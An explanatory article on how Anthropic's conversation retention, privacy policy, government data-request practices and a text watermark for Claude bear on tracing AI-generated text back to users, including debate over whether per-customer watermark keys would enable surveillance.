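Anthropic can connect much of Claude's recent output with an account without using the watermark, because it stores the conversations. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the retention periods for personal plans, and its *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives those for business products and the API. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* adds a rule for the company's most capable models.

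| Conversations | How long Anthropic keeps them |
|---|---|
| Personal plans (Free, Pro and Max) | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days |
| Personal plans, if the user allows training | Up to five years in the training system, in a de-identified form |
| Claude for Work and Claude for Enterprise | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days |
| API | Usually up to 30 days |
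| Mythos-class models, including Fable 5, for customers with a zero-retention agreement | 30 days |
| Chats flagged for breaking the usage policy | Up to two years |
| Chats submitted with feedback | Five years |

Anthropic may keep conversations longer if the law requires it or to deal with policy violations. The rule for Mythos-class models took effect on 9 June 2026, and Anthropic introduced it to look for patterns of misuse across many requests. When customers use these models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Agent Platform, the stored data stays with Amazon or Google. Anthropic says that, by default, its staff can't read conversations stored under this rule, and that it logs every review.

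Searching stored conversations can identify the source of a much shorter text than a watermark can. An unusual sentence of a dozen words may appear in only one chat, whereas a watermark with a separate key for each customer would typically need several hundred tokens. A text search would also work on Claude's output from before the watermark. Anthropic doesn't say on its retention pages whether it ever searches stored conversations this way.

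The account then provides the link to a person. Under the privacy policy that took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic collects payment details and information about the user's device and connection, according to a copy on ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to privacy policies. In some circumstances, Anthropic may also ask users to verify their age or identity, which can involve an identity document, a photo or video, and measurements of the face. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the July changes apply only to personal accounts. The company revised the policy again on 12 September, so some details may have changed.

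### When a government asks for the data

Anthropic's policy is to give governments user data only in response to valid legal process, such as a subpoena or a warrant, except in emergencies that may lead to imminent physical harm or death. Anthropic says it normally tells users when someone requests their data, unless the law forbids it or a rare exception applies. If the data belongs to a business customer, it generally asks the government to contact that customer first.

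The number of requests has been small. This is Anthropic's own count for July to December 2025:

| Type of request | Requests | Accounts | Requests in which Anthropic provided data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content, such as prompts and answers | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Account details, such as names and email addresses | 20 | 55 | 7 |
| Emergency | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Preservation of data while an agency seeks a legal order | 7 | 29 | Not applicable |

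OpenAI received 75 requests for content and 224 for other data in the same six months. Anthropic reports US national security requests separately and only as a range, which was 0 to 99 for all of 2024.

These figures predate the watermark, and in September 2026 Anthropic's transparency page listed no newer report. They also don't show whether any agency gave Anthropic a text and asked who generated it.

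An essay on the discussion site LessWrong, *Anthropic’s New Privacy Policy*, argues that users shouldn't rely on the promise to require a subpoena or warrant. The privacy policy is the binding document, and it allows more than the promise does. Its July version lets Anthropic share personal data when the company has a "good-faith belief" that this is reasonably necessary for purposes that include preventing serious harm to people or property and dealing with illegal activity.

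The July wording was less of a change than the criticism might suggest, though. The previous version, which ConductAtlas shows alongside it, already allowed Anthropic to give data to government authorities in response to their requests or to help with investigations, and it didn't mention a warrant either.

### How an ordinary watermark could still help an investigation

Even if a watermark contains no identifier, an investigator can learn from it which company to ask. Suppose the police have an anonymous threatening letter. Law enforcement agencies can apply to use the detector, and a positive result would suggest that Anthropic might have the conversation in which Claude wrote the letter. The police could then seek a legal order for that conversation and the account details, and would identify the user from those records rather than from the watermark.

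This would work only if the conversation still existed. If someone generated the letter through the API, Anthropic would normally have deleted the record within 30 days. If they used a personal account and never deleted the chat, the record could still exist years later.

Submitting a text to the detector also gives Anthropic a copy, which it could technically compare with stored conversations to find the user. There is no sign that Anthropic does this, but its help page doesn't rule it out.

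Files raise less concern. Anthropic says that a Content Credential carries no identifying information about the user and that its file checker doesn't send the company a copy of the file. The file may still contain other information, such as the author name that a word processor adds.

Writing style can also identify people who have published a lot, whether or not they used AI. In SFist's *Writer Discovers Claude Opus Can Identify Her From 125 Words* (2026), a writer found that Claude Opus could recognise her from a short unpublished passage. It was less successful with her friends who had published little, and wrongly attributed one private message to two of the author's close friends, who had more writing online. A draft that Claude only proofread keeps most of the writer's style, so the style may reveal more about who wrote it than the watermark does.

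### Does the watermark make surveillance easier?

After Anthropic's announcement, some users feared that the watermark secretly identified them. They also worried that a company able to mark text without readers noticing could later mark one person's text differently, and then recognise anything that person published with Claude's help. The company could connect a pseudonymous blog with a letter signed in the author's real name, and a government might then pressure it to reveal the connection.

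Others replied that Anthropic already has the conversations and could pass them on without a watermark. This argument is strong for recent chats. Anthropic can read both the prompt and the answer in its stored records, so it could learn far more from them than from the pattern of words in a published text. Hiding an identifier would add little and would break a public promise.

The reply is weaker after Anthropic deletes a conversation, because it can no longer look up who asked for the text. If each customer had a separate key, Anthropic could still trace any published copy to the account for as long as it kept the key and the customer's details. The same would apply to customers whose agreements prevent Anthropic from storing their conversations. Separate keys would therefore undermine the protection people expect from deleting a chat. The possibility of separate keys is the main reason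 an audit would be useful even though Anthropic already holds so much other data.
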